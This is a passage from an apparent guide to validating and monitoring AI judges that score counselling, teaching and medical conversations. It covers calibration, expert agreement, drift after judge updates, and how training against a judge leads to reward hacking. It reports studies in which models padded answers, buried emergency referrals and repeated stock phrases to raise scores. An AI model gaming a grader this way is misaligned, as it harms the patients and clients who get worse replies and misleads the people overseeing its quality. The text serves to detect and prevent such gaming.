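| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 90.3% | 91.0% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.24 | 94.3% | 55.0% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.24 | 71.4% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| Choosing the longer transcript | – | 83.2% | 83.2% | 61.3% | 61.3% |

Scoring each conversation separately and comparing the two scores worked about as well as the best paired judging. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 were nearly useless at paired judging because they chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. The results may be slightly inflated because Züfle and colleagues tried several prompts and reported the best one for each model.

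The best single judges were right on about 94% of clear pairs. On ordinary pairs they were right only 66% of the time, 5 points better than choosing the longer transcript. Length probably works here because people who are enjoying themselves keep talking. A judge that relies on length is using a sign of a good conversation without assessing what made it good.

Enjoyment may be hard to detect from outside. *Multi modal perceived conversation success prediction for spontaneous autistic and non-autistic dyadic interactions* (2026) trained a model on several kinds of behaviour from the same corpus, including the timing of turns. The model explained about 10% of the variation in participants' ratings (a correlation of roughly 0.31), close to the best judge's result. Neither study asked trained observers to rate the calls, so we can't tell whether experts would have done better.

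### What calibration changed

The four judges also used the 0-to-10 scale differently, so a 7 from one didn't mean the same as a 7 from another. Züfle and colleagues had each judge score 32 conversations with known participant ratings, then adjusted all its scores to have the same average and spread as those ratings:

$$\text{calibrated score} = \mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}(c - \mu_m)$$

Here $c$ is the judge's score, $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the average and standard deviation of its scores on the 32 conversations, and $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the same figures for the participants' scores. If the judge's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the participants' scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, a 7 from the judge becomes a 9 and a 3 becomes a 7.

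On conversations outside the 32, this calibration cut the average distance between the judges' score distributions and the participants' from 0.69 to 0.48. A method that minimised the distance directly cut it to 0.41. Neither method changed the order of any judge's scores, so Phi-4's rank correlation with the participants stayed at 0.32. After calibration, even a judge that scored at random could match the participants' average and spread.

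Züfle and colleagues then tested the judges on 200 voice calls in which a person booked or changed a flight with a human agent or one of four AI systems. Raters compared pairs of calls on whether the agent completed the task and how human it sounded. They agreed with one another on 84.2% of pairs for task completion and 86.7% for how human the agent sounded. The best judges agreed with the raters on 64.7% and 67.2% of pairs, while always choosing the shorter call matched the raters on 65.0% and 60.4%.

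Calibrating the judges on the CANDOR calls reduced the average distance between their overall scores on the flight calls from 1.44 to 0.29, but did not make them better at telling good calls from bad ones. A judge that had learned from CANDOR to score long conversations higher would also have done badly on the flight calls, because the better ones tended to be shorter.

### Six conditions and their tests

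Agreement between a judge and experts is good evidence of quality under the following conditions, which a service can check one by one.

1. The experts agree for reasons tied to the criterion. The MET project warns that if agreement becomes the goal, raters will drift towards trivial things such as whether the teacher wore a tie. To test this, edit some transcripts and give them to experts who haven't seen the originals. Removing the helper's one specific response to the person should lower the warmth score. Changing the person's name or spelling shouldn't.

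2. The experts scored without seeing the judge's output. If a service isn't sure that they did, it can have other experts score a random part of the sample blind. A sharp fall in agreement would mean that the first group had borrowed some of the judge's scores, as Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers did with GPT-4's tags.

3. The experts had the information that the criterion needs. If hearing the recording or reading the person's earlier messages changes their scores, the transcript alone wasn't enough. Where the criterion is about how the person felt, the service should ask the person too.

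4. The judge and the experts agree on borderline and severe cases. CANDOR is a good example of why this matters, since a test on clear pairs alone would have made the judges look excellent. The test is whether agreement holds in the validation report's separate figures for these cases. Severe cases may also matter most for outcomes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a CBT study that found no steady link between competence and outcome, although the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst.

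5. The tested conversations resemble those the judge now grades. The service can compare their length, topics and level of risk, but a more direct test is to have experts score a fresh random sample and see whether agreement holds. This is especially important after a developer trains a chatbot to earn higher scores from the judge, because the training may change its conversations in ways that no expert has graded.

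6. The scores relate to an outcome, or the criterion is a professional duty that needs no outcome to justify it. For an outcome, the service can check whether people do better after conversations with higher scores, comparing people who started with similar problems. The MET project advises schools to keep checking this with their own data, because any measure can become distorted in use.

The first five conditions make the experts' scores more trustworthy, but only the sixth concerns whether the standard is worth following. Experts can meet the first five and still follow a school of thought that doesn't help anyone, or hold different views of good practice, as the three psychiatrists did.

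### Duties that don't depend on outcomes

Outcome data can't justify every grading criterion. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 people who contact the support service later attempts suicide, and that asking about suicide would halve the rate (invented figures). An experiment would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No responsible service would run it, because one group's helpers would have to avoid asking. The service can still reasonably require the question, because a helper who doesn't ask may miss someone in immediate danger.

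Other duties apply whether or not they benefit the client. For example, a client is entitled to know who will see the transcript, even if knowing doesn't speed recovery. For criteria like these, experts are the right authority on whether the helper met the standard, so a judge that reliably agrees with them is measuring what it should.

Guarino and Stacy question whether researchers should validate lesson scores mainly against test results, because raters may notice valuable teaching that the tests don't cover. Likewise, a clinic that kept only the criteria that predict symptom scores might drop some that protect clients' dignity or privacy.

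People can protect any favourite technique from evidence by calling it a duty. Many professional rules began as predictions about what would help, and those predictions may be wrong. If people leave the chat when a helper asks about suicide by rote, the service needs to know. It might keep the duty to ask but change how helpers ask. That duty justifies grading only whether the helper asked. Whether the helper handled the answer well is a separate criterion and needs its own evidence.

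Before looking at any outcome data, a service can sort its criteria by asking whether it would keep each one even if a large, careful study found no benefit. It would keep the requirement to tell clients which people can read their transcripts. It would probably drop the tutoring rule that gives 0 for pointing out an error directly, because that rule makes sense only if pupils learn more when they find the error themselves. Criteria like this one need evidence from outcomes, even if the judge and the experts agree closely.

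The service should then report the duties separately as pass or fail. If it averages them with everything else, a helper can make up for a missed question about suicide with a high score for warmth.

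## What happens when a system is optimised against the judge

So far the support service has used its judge only to measure conversations. Suppose it now uses the scores to train a chatbot. The chatbot writes eight replies to the same message, the judge scores them, and training makes the above-average replies more likely and the others less likely. After a few hundred rounds the scores will almost certainly be higher, but the replies may not be any better.

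Grader gaming means raising the judge's score without raising quality, whether or not anyone intends it. Researchers call it reward hacking when it happens in training. A team can also do it without training a model, for example by trying twenty prompts and keeping the one that scores best.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

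$$\text{judge's score} = \text{quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Bias here means anything other than quality that consistently changes the score, such as the judge's preference for long answers or reassuring phrases. Training uses only the total score, which combines quality and bias, so it reinforces whatever raises that total most easily. If saying "that sounds really hard" raises the score as much as working out what the person needs, the chatbot will learn the phrase first, because it can already write it on every attempt.

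Wang and colleagues gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus to the reward whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs. On a test of following instructions, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116, but a bonus for self-praise only at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise had been more common in bad ones. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a model would plausibly learn a shortcut sooner when it tends to accompany good answers. Such a shortcut is also harder to notice in a validation sample because it looks like a sign of quality.

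### Why agreement measured beforehand isn't enough

Suppose the service's validation sample includes excellent and terrible conversations, so quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's taste for reassurance adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 (invented numbers, ignoring noise). Its scores then correlate with quality at 0.93. But eight replies from one chatbot to one message are much more alike. If their quality varies by only 0.3 points and the reassurance error still varies by 0.4, the correlation falls to 0.60. When training favours the high scorers, only about a third of the gain in score is a gain in quality:

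$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.36$$

In this example, quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality starts to fall when the shortcut does harm, for instance when a chatbot surrounds an urgent instruction with so much reassurance that the person misses it.

Training also produces conversations of a kind that the validation sample barely contained. Suppose the judge always mistakes a certain stock phrase for warmth, and the phrase appears in 2 of the 200 conversations that the supervisors graded. Those two mistakes lower agreement by one percentage point. If training spreads the phrase to 60% of replies, the same mistake distorts most of the judge's scores.

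Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, did check their judging criteria against human scores first. They were training a small model to write the next line of everyday conversations. The judge compared each line with what the person had said, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information. The researchers chose these two criteria from four because a strong model's scores on them correlated with human scores at more than 0.5.

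During training, the judge's score rose to about 1.8 out of 2 when the model reasoned before replying, and to about 1.4 when it didn't. Two people then compared 100 lines from each version with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The model's win rate against the real lines had been 36.5% before training, but neither trained version won any comparisons. The trained models wrote long, over-accommodating replies full of needless affirmation. Some replies repeated recent lines word for word or offered several alternatives in brackets. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks, but the model learned others.

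The validation was weaker than it sounds, though. The strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, cost too much to use in training, so the researchers used a far smaller judge after finding that its scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. If Claude's scores correlate with people's at 0.5, and the small judge's with Claude's at 0.5, the correlation between the small judge and people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The study therefore shows how badly training can go with a loosely checked judge. A better judge might have taken longer to exploit, and the tricks did work less well on Claude.

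### Medical answers that covered more and helped less

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a larger experiment on medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on medical questions, each with a checklist of roughly 30 criteria. A judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share met. They trained the model three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

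They then tested it on HealthBench using two scores. Rubric coverage is based on criteria written for each question, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is based on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the training never used. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from a different company than the training judge, graded both.

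Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In an eight-billion-parameter version, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Published work usually reports only coverage, which would have shown an improvement here.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When the whole message was "My baby has a fever", the model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. The researchers also showed two judges pairs of answers without a rubric. Among the pairs where a judge had a stable preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer about 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna about 94%.

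### How easy criteria pay for a missed referral

A weighted sum lets a reply make up for one failure with several small successes. Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever, which needs urgent medical attention. In the invented rubric below, referring the parent to urgent care earns three times as many points as any other item.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
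| *Urgent care* | | | |
| Tells the parent to go to the emergency department now | 3 | Met | Missed |
| Lists warning signs | 1 | Met | Met |
| Says what to tell the doctor | 1 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 1 | Met | Met |
| *Comfort* | | | |
| Suggests offering feeds more often | 1 | Missed | Met |
| Suggests light clothing | 1 | Missed | Met |
| Suggests keeping the room cool | 1 | Missed | Met |
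| Suggests letting the baby rest | 1 | Missed | Met |
| **Weighted sum** | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| **Grouped** | 10 | 6 | 4 |

With a weighted sum, training reinforces reply B, which could leave the baby at home. Giving the referral even more points would reverse the order here, but only if some of the chatbot's replies include a referral. If all eight replies to a message omit it, its weight has no effect, and the easy criteria determine which replies training reinforces. In the consultation experiment, tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the points for formatting and duplicates left appropriateness at 25.3.

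The researchers could see the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its most important sentence, gain a medical term and still receive a much higher reward. Any service can run this test on its own judge in an afternoon.

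Grouping changes what each criterion is worth. In the last row of the table, a group earns its points only if the reply meets every criterion in it, so reply B gets nothing for urgent care. The gain from learning to meet one criterion every time, instead of never, then depends on the rest of its group:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{points in the group}}{\text{total points}} \times \text{chance of meeting all the others in the group}$$

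If the chatbot gives the referral in 10% of its replies and reliably meets the other urgent-care criteria, learning to list warning signs would be worth 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06 of the total, compared with 0.10 under a weighted sum. Learning to give the referral would be worth 0.6 instead of 0.3. The referral would therefore be worth ten times as much as the warning signs, up from three times under the weighted sum. The calculation assumes meeting one criterion doesn't affect the chance of meeting another.

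The researchers recommend sorting each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A language model then rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that cancels the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares this method with other changes to the reward.

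| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Grouped, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

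Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and rewriting them added a little more. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing, so length alone wasn't the problem. Asking the judge for one overall score out of 10 worked just as well as strict grouping, and so did giving partial credit within groups. None of these scoring methods rewards any criterion separately.

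Even the best of them is far below the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, as they do for reply B, so a chatbot still gains points by adding material. Adding one criterion for whether replies answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. But that criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the test was no longer fully independent of the training.

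A service may not need to optimise against a judge. When the researchers trained the model to imitate a published set of good answers instead, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage matched the best of the judge-trained versions. However, the model's score on a multiple-choice medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5. Imitation might still be the better choice for a chatbot that mainly talks to patients.

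### Counselling replies that began with "Okay"

The digital health company Sword Health saw a similar pattern in counselling. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply in 10,000 excerpts from real conversations. Their grader was a reward model with no rubric, which returned a single number for how likely psychologists were to prefer a reply. It had learned from about 30,000 examples based on psychologists' judgements.

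They measured quality separately with MindEval, a test that several of the same researchers helped build. In MindEval, the counselling model talks to 50 simulated patients, and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end.

The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A client will notice the repetition, although one such reply does no harm. Replies also grew longer and often ended by offering the client two options. About half of the fall in the MindEval score came from the criterion that covers natural language and freedom from repeated phrases. The other four criteria also fell, by 0.12 to 0.25 points each, so the decline wasn't only in style.

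Baldo and colleagues tried correcting the reward while training was under way. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent replies along with their scores and looked for bad habits that high-scoring replies shared. It could add one penalty at a time, written as a rule that a judge can check on a single reply. A smaller model then checked every new reply against the current list:

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward model's score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties triggered}$$

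Each penalty stayed on the list until the sampled replies stopped triggering it. Over the run, the language model wrote 20 penalties, including ones for asking several questions at once, giving unrequested lectures and opening with filler such as "Okay, so". The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew just as it had before, until a penalty covered them.

With the penalties, the MindEval score reached 3.92 and ended at 3.80, compared with 3.37 without them. The same model wrote the penalties and judged MindEval, which could have favoured the new method, but two other judges found gaps at least as large. The score still fell somewhat because the method can only penalise a habit that has already started to spread. The penalties also reflect one model's standard for good counselling. Some discourage offering the client a choice or softening an interpretation with "tell me if this misses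 the mark", and many counsellors would defend both practices.

Adding about 15,000 examples to show the reward model which habits to avoid didn't prevent the decline. When the researchers ran the training again, the score rose and fell as before, and the new penalties were mostly for different habits. On held-out preferences, the old reward model had picked the psychologists' choice 78.5% of the time and the new one 78.6%, but these figures didn't predict what either would reward after 200 steps of training. Training on longer exchanges, in which the grader could see the chatbot's earlier replies, didn't prevent the decline either.

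### Whether experts confirm the change

Both the consultation and the counselling experiments use a model's score to measure quality. Nobody has shown that physicians or psychologists would rate the later replies lower. The consultation researchers did compare DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians on existing HealthBench answers. Its F1 against individual physicians was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but on complex responses it was 0.45 against the average physician's 0.57. That check didn't cover the trained model's answers, which were much longer.

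Appropriateness probably did fall, because judges from three model families all recorded a drop. The size of the drop is much less certain, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro put it at 28 points, GPT-5.6-luna at 19 and a relative of the training judge at 8. Judges do share errors, but the shared preference for long answers that Ansari and colleagues observed would more likely hide the drop than create it.

For TherapyGym, Huang and colleagues had two clinicians rate 20 conversations from the untrained therapist chatbot and 20 from the trained one, without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clinicians' average skill rating rose from 0.15 to 0.57, nearly the same as the judge's rise from 0.16 to 0.59. The two clinicians were co-authors of the study, but a clinician from outside the project rated 20 of the same conversations and also found a large improvement, from 0.19 to 0.69.

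After training, the judge recorded fewer safety failures than the clinicians did. Its average rate fell from 0.38 to 0.13, while theirs fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The judge found that the chatbot had failed to address a crisis in 10% of conversations, and the clinicians found this in 20%. With only 20 conversations, the difference could be chance, but a service should follow up a gap like this. The safety penalty in the reward clearly mattered, because without it the judge's rate of safety failures ended at 0.43, slightly worse than before training, even though its skill score still rose to 0.53.

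Several differences could explain why TherapyGym turned out better than the consultation experiment. The chatbot started with almost none of the skills on the scale, so it had plenty of room for real improvement. The judge rated nine broad skills over a whole conversation instead of checking 30 separate items. Huang and colleagues had also dropped two skills on which their experts agreed poorly. The judge's scores were also harder to inflate with jargon or padding. When the researchers inserted extra therapy jargon into 320 conversations, the average score went from 0.232 to 0.228, and padding the replies had a similar effect. In the consultation experiment, the equivalent edit had raised the reward by 7.3 points.

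But the clinicians used the same scale as the judge, so their ratings support only the judge-to-expert inference. If the trained chatbot had become rigid or repetitive in ways the scale doesn't cover, neither the judge nor the clinicians would have recorded it. The patients were simulated, so the study can't show whether real patients would recover.

### What to measure during training

A service that trains its chatbot against an AI judge needs to have measures in place before it starts that the training can't directly influence. It can set aside a few hundred messages and some criteria that are never used in the reward. The criteria should cover qualities that the rubric's writers took for granted, such as whether the reply answers the question and puts urgent advice first. The chatbot's replies to the same messages before this training provide the baseline.

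A second judge should come from a different model family. In the consultation experiment, coverage rose 17.7 points and appropriateness fell 8.2 when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same answers, coverage rose only 5.5 points and appropriateness fell 28.1. A team that relied on Doubao-lite would have seen a large improvement with only a small side effect.

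In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found through regular checks that a model's score from the judge used in training can keep rising while a second judge's score falls. They trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240. By step 600, Claude's score had slipped from 31% to about 28%, while GPT-4o mini's had reached 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so the team used it only for occasional checks.

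Checks need to start early. When the consultation researchers repeated their training and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first save, at step 50. A team that first checked at step 100 would have found the drop only after most of it had happened.

Simple counts are easy to compute and don't depend on any judge. The service can track average length, the number of questions per reply, the most common opening words and the phrases whose frequency has grown most since training began. It should look at high-scoring replies separately, because a new habit shows up there first. Wang and colleagues date the start of reward hacking to the step at which both the gap between the biased and unbiased scores has widened and a large share of high-scoring replies use the shortcut. In ordinary training nobody knows the shortcut in advance, so someone has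 to read a sample of the high-scoring replies to look for it.

Finally, experts should score fresh replies from several points in training, including the start, the point where the second judge's scores peak, and the end. They should see the replies in random order, without knowing which stage each came from. It also helps to ask them a question outside the rubric, such as which of two replies they would rather a client received.

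The number of replies experts need to grade depends on how small a fall in the pass rate the service wants to detect. If experts pass 54% of replies before training, grading 50 from each stage is enough to detect a fall to 26% about four times out of five. Detecting a fall to 44% as reliably takes nearly 400 from each stage. Most services can have experts grade 50 replies per stage but not 400, so they will have to rely on experts to detect large changes and on the second judge to detect small ones.

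### Reading the curves and deciding when to stop

The direction of each judge's curve matters more than the size of the gap between two judges, because one may simply be stricter. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias moves a judge's whole curve up or down but can't make one curve fall while the other rises. However, a judge's bias can also change as the replies change, so the experts' scores are the final check.

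| Training judge | Second judge on held-out criteria | Experts | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rise | Replies are improving | Continue |
| Rises | Level | Level | Useful gains have run out | Stop |
| Rises | Falls | Fall | Reward hacking | Return to an earlier version |
| Rises | Rises | Level or fall | Both judges share an error | Correct the judges or rubric and validate again |
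| Rises | Falls | Rise | The second judge or its criteria are wrong | Check them before stopping |

The service should fix its stopping rule before training, since a rising score makes it tempting to carry on. A reasonable rule is to stop when the second judge's score is below its best by more than the margin of error at two checks in a row. The service should also stop at once if a new kind of dangerous reply appears, regardless of the average scores. It should then go back to the best earlier version. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so experts should compare that version with the untrained chatbot on new messages before anyone uses it.

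Some methods delay the decline. Rubric Dropout, the method Yang and colleagues' paper is named after, ignores a random portion of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the score every time. All replies to the same message are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. With about half of the criteria dropped, Claude's average score late in training was 30.1 instead of 28.2 on medical questions and 57.4 instead of 50.4 on science questions. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Each figure comes from a single training run. The method is worth using because it requires few resources, but a service would still need to watch the curves and stop training in time.

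If the service later adds a held-out criterion to the reward, that criterion can no longer reveal gaming and needs a replacement. The same applies to the second judge, because once its scores influence training, the chatbot can start to learn its biases too.

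## Noticing when the judge, the conversations or the standard has changed

A validation study tests a judge at one point in time. Afterwards the vendor updates the model, different people contact the support service, and its supervisors revise their ideas of good practice. Any of these can cause calibration drift, a change over time in how the judge's scores relate to expert scores.

Suppose the supervisors regularly grade 200 random conversations on whether the helper agreed on a next step, and a dashboard shows how far the judge's pass rate exceeds theirs. The gap rises from 12.5 to 25 percentage points, which is too much to attribute to chance. The table gives three possible reasons (all numbers are invented).

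| What happened | Judge passes | Supervisors pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first sample) | 125 | 100 | 12.5 points |
| An update made the judge more lenient | 150 | 100 | 25 points |
| Helpers began sending links to an app, which only the judge counts as a next step | 150 | 100 | 25 points |
| Supervisors began to expect a date for the next step | 125 | 75 | 25 points |

The dashboard shows the same movement whether the judge, the conversations or the standard has changed. Even from the separate pass rates, you can't tell whether the judge has become more lenient or helpers have picked up a new habit.

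The service can find out why scores have changed by regrading an anchor set, a fixed collection of old conversations with their original expert scores. If the current judge grades the anchors differently from before, the judge has changed. If supervisors regrade them differently without seeing the old scores, the standard has changed. If neither has changed, the new conversations are the likely cause.

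### Updates that move the scores

A new version of the same model can grade very differently. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review random submissions to a machine-learning conference. The share they accepted fell by 52 percentage points between the two Claude versions and by 53 between the two Gemini versions. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance, and running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers.

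The closest evidence for teaching is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which twelve models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average mark differed by at least 19 points in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its pupils' writing would have appeared to get much worse.

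All twelve models' correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school tracking only that correlation could easily have missed the change. But weighted kappa, which is partly sensitive to leniency, changed in four of the five pairs.

The judge can also change even if nobody chooses a new model. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge gave different labels to the same answers a day later. The likely cause was the program that sent the requests, which had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens before the researchers' prompt. The researchers turned off automatic updates and re-scored the affected comparisons in a single batch. A service should therefore record the version of the connecting software as well as the model and the prompt. Fixing the model version helps only while the vendor keeps offering it. One of Sunkavalli's twelve models became unavailable partway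 through the study.

### Level, order and resolution

People often expect a newer judge to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score as:

$$\text{score} = g(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $z$ is the judge's assessment of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, $w$ is the weight it gives each one, $b$ is its general leniency, and $g$ turns the result into a score on the scale. An update that changes $b$ shifts the scores up or down, while one that changes $w$ can reverse the order of two items. If $g$ becomes flat, good and bad items get the same score.

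The average can't distinguish these changes, as four invented warmth scores show.

| Conversation | Old judge | Level changed | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

If only the level of the scores has changed, the service can recalibrate by subtracting a point. If the order has changed, the service can't convert old scores to new ones, because A and B both had a 2 and now have a 1 and a 4. To compare one month with another, it has to rescore its old conversations with the new judge or keep the old judge. If every conversation gets a 4, recalibration can't help because the scores don't distinguish between conversations, and the service should not use the new judge.

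Zhang and Yang found roughly one example of each kind of change. They used 48 anchors (12 clean proposals, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and a larger pool of proposals chosen without regard to their flaws. Shifts are given in standard deviations of the scores.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
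| Shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Main change | Level | Order | Resolution |

Qwen's shift was nearly the same on both sets. Gemma's was clear only on the constructed anchors, and its interval on the pool included zero. Gemma's small average shift combined large movements in opposite directions. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Such a change can be an improvement, and of the six judges, the new Gemma tracked the human reviewers' soundness scores best, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. If an update changes a judge's ranking, the service should ask its experts which ranking is better before it rejects the update.

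The new Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones, so a supervisor who spot-checked its comments would have noticed nothing wrong. The update also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, though part of that was noise, since the old Mistral replaced 38% of its own selection when it was run again.

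Recalibration has limits even when the main change is in the overall level of scores. For Qwen, a straight-line adjustment could correct most of the average shift, but it accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Some of that variation was run-to-run noise. For 56% of Sunkavalli's essays, the strictest of the cheap models gave a fail where the human marks gave a pass. Calibrating it on 100 essays cut that share to 10%, but the model then wrongly passed another 16% of the set, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

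### An audit before switching

Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new judge with about 200 calls before relying on its scores. For example, scoring 48 anchors twice with each of the two judge versions takes 192 calls. The team running the audit then asks three questions in order.

1. Has the score lost resolution? If more than half of the new scores are the same number, or the new judge barely separates clean anchors from flawed ones (a difference below 0.30 standard deviations), withhold it.
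2. Has the order changed? If the two versions rank the anchors less consistently than either version does when it runs twice, rescore or keep the old judge.
3. Has the level changed? If more than 10% of anchors fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, calibrate the new scores.

They set the thresholds by convention after seeing some of the results, then tried the first and third on two commercial updates not used in choosing them. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, while DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 more lenient than its smaller one. The audit correctly found that neither had lost resolution and recommended calibrating both. On 220 more proposals, the shift between the GPT models was larger, at 0.73, and the two versions disagreed about a pass on 33% instead of 12.5%. Calibration cut that to 19%. The anchors had overstated Gemma's shift and understated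 this one, so they are better for identifying the kind of change than for measuring its size.

The second question needs a margin for chance. Taken literally, it would require rescoring after every update with published repeat runs, including Qwen's and GPT's, because in each case the judge ranked items slightly less consistently across versions than within one. The test for identical scores works only for criteria graded on a scale. At least half the grades on a yes-or-no criterion are always the same, so the service should check sensitivity and specificity for those criteria instead.

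About 24 anchors were enough for the judges that were working properly, provided the anchors included both clean and flawed items. But the right anchors depend on the task. The Mistral update that ruined the scores on research proposals left the judge still able to separate good from bad in code reviews, and rewording the proposal prompt restored part of the lost spread in scores. A counselling or teaching service therefore can't rely on results from research proposals to decide whether an update is safe for its own rubric.

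### Watching the anchors continuously

An audit works when the service's operators know an update is coming. For unannounced changes, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside ordinary grading and is designed to distinguish a change in the judge from a decline in the product.

1. Experts score the anchors before monitoring starts, and nobody alters those scores afterwards. Li used 200 anchors with existing human ratings.
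2. The judge scores every anchor once. Its average distance from the experts becomes the baseline. The judge can be too lenient at this stage, as long as its leniency stays the same.
3. After every fifth ordinary item, the current judge re-scores one anchor picked at random.
4. A running test checks whether the distance from the experts has moved in either direction.
5. A separate test watches the scores of ordinary items for a fall in quality.
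6. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the quality test, or within a set number of items after it, the monitor blames the judge. If only the quality test raises an alarm in that time, it blames the system.

The fourth step works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. For a judge that may have become more lenient, the balance after $n$ re-scorings is:

$$\text{balance} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(d_i - d_0)\bigr)$$

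Here $d_i$ is the judge's score minus the experts' score on the latest anchor, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $d_0$ is the baseline, and $\lambda_i$ is a stake that depends only on earlier results. The balance starts at 1. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks it. With five criteria and two directions there are ten balances, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%. If the judge becomes more lenient by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, $d_i$ rises by 0.1. With a stake of 1 and no noise, the balance then grows by 10% with each re-scoring and passes 100 at the 49th.

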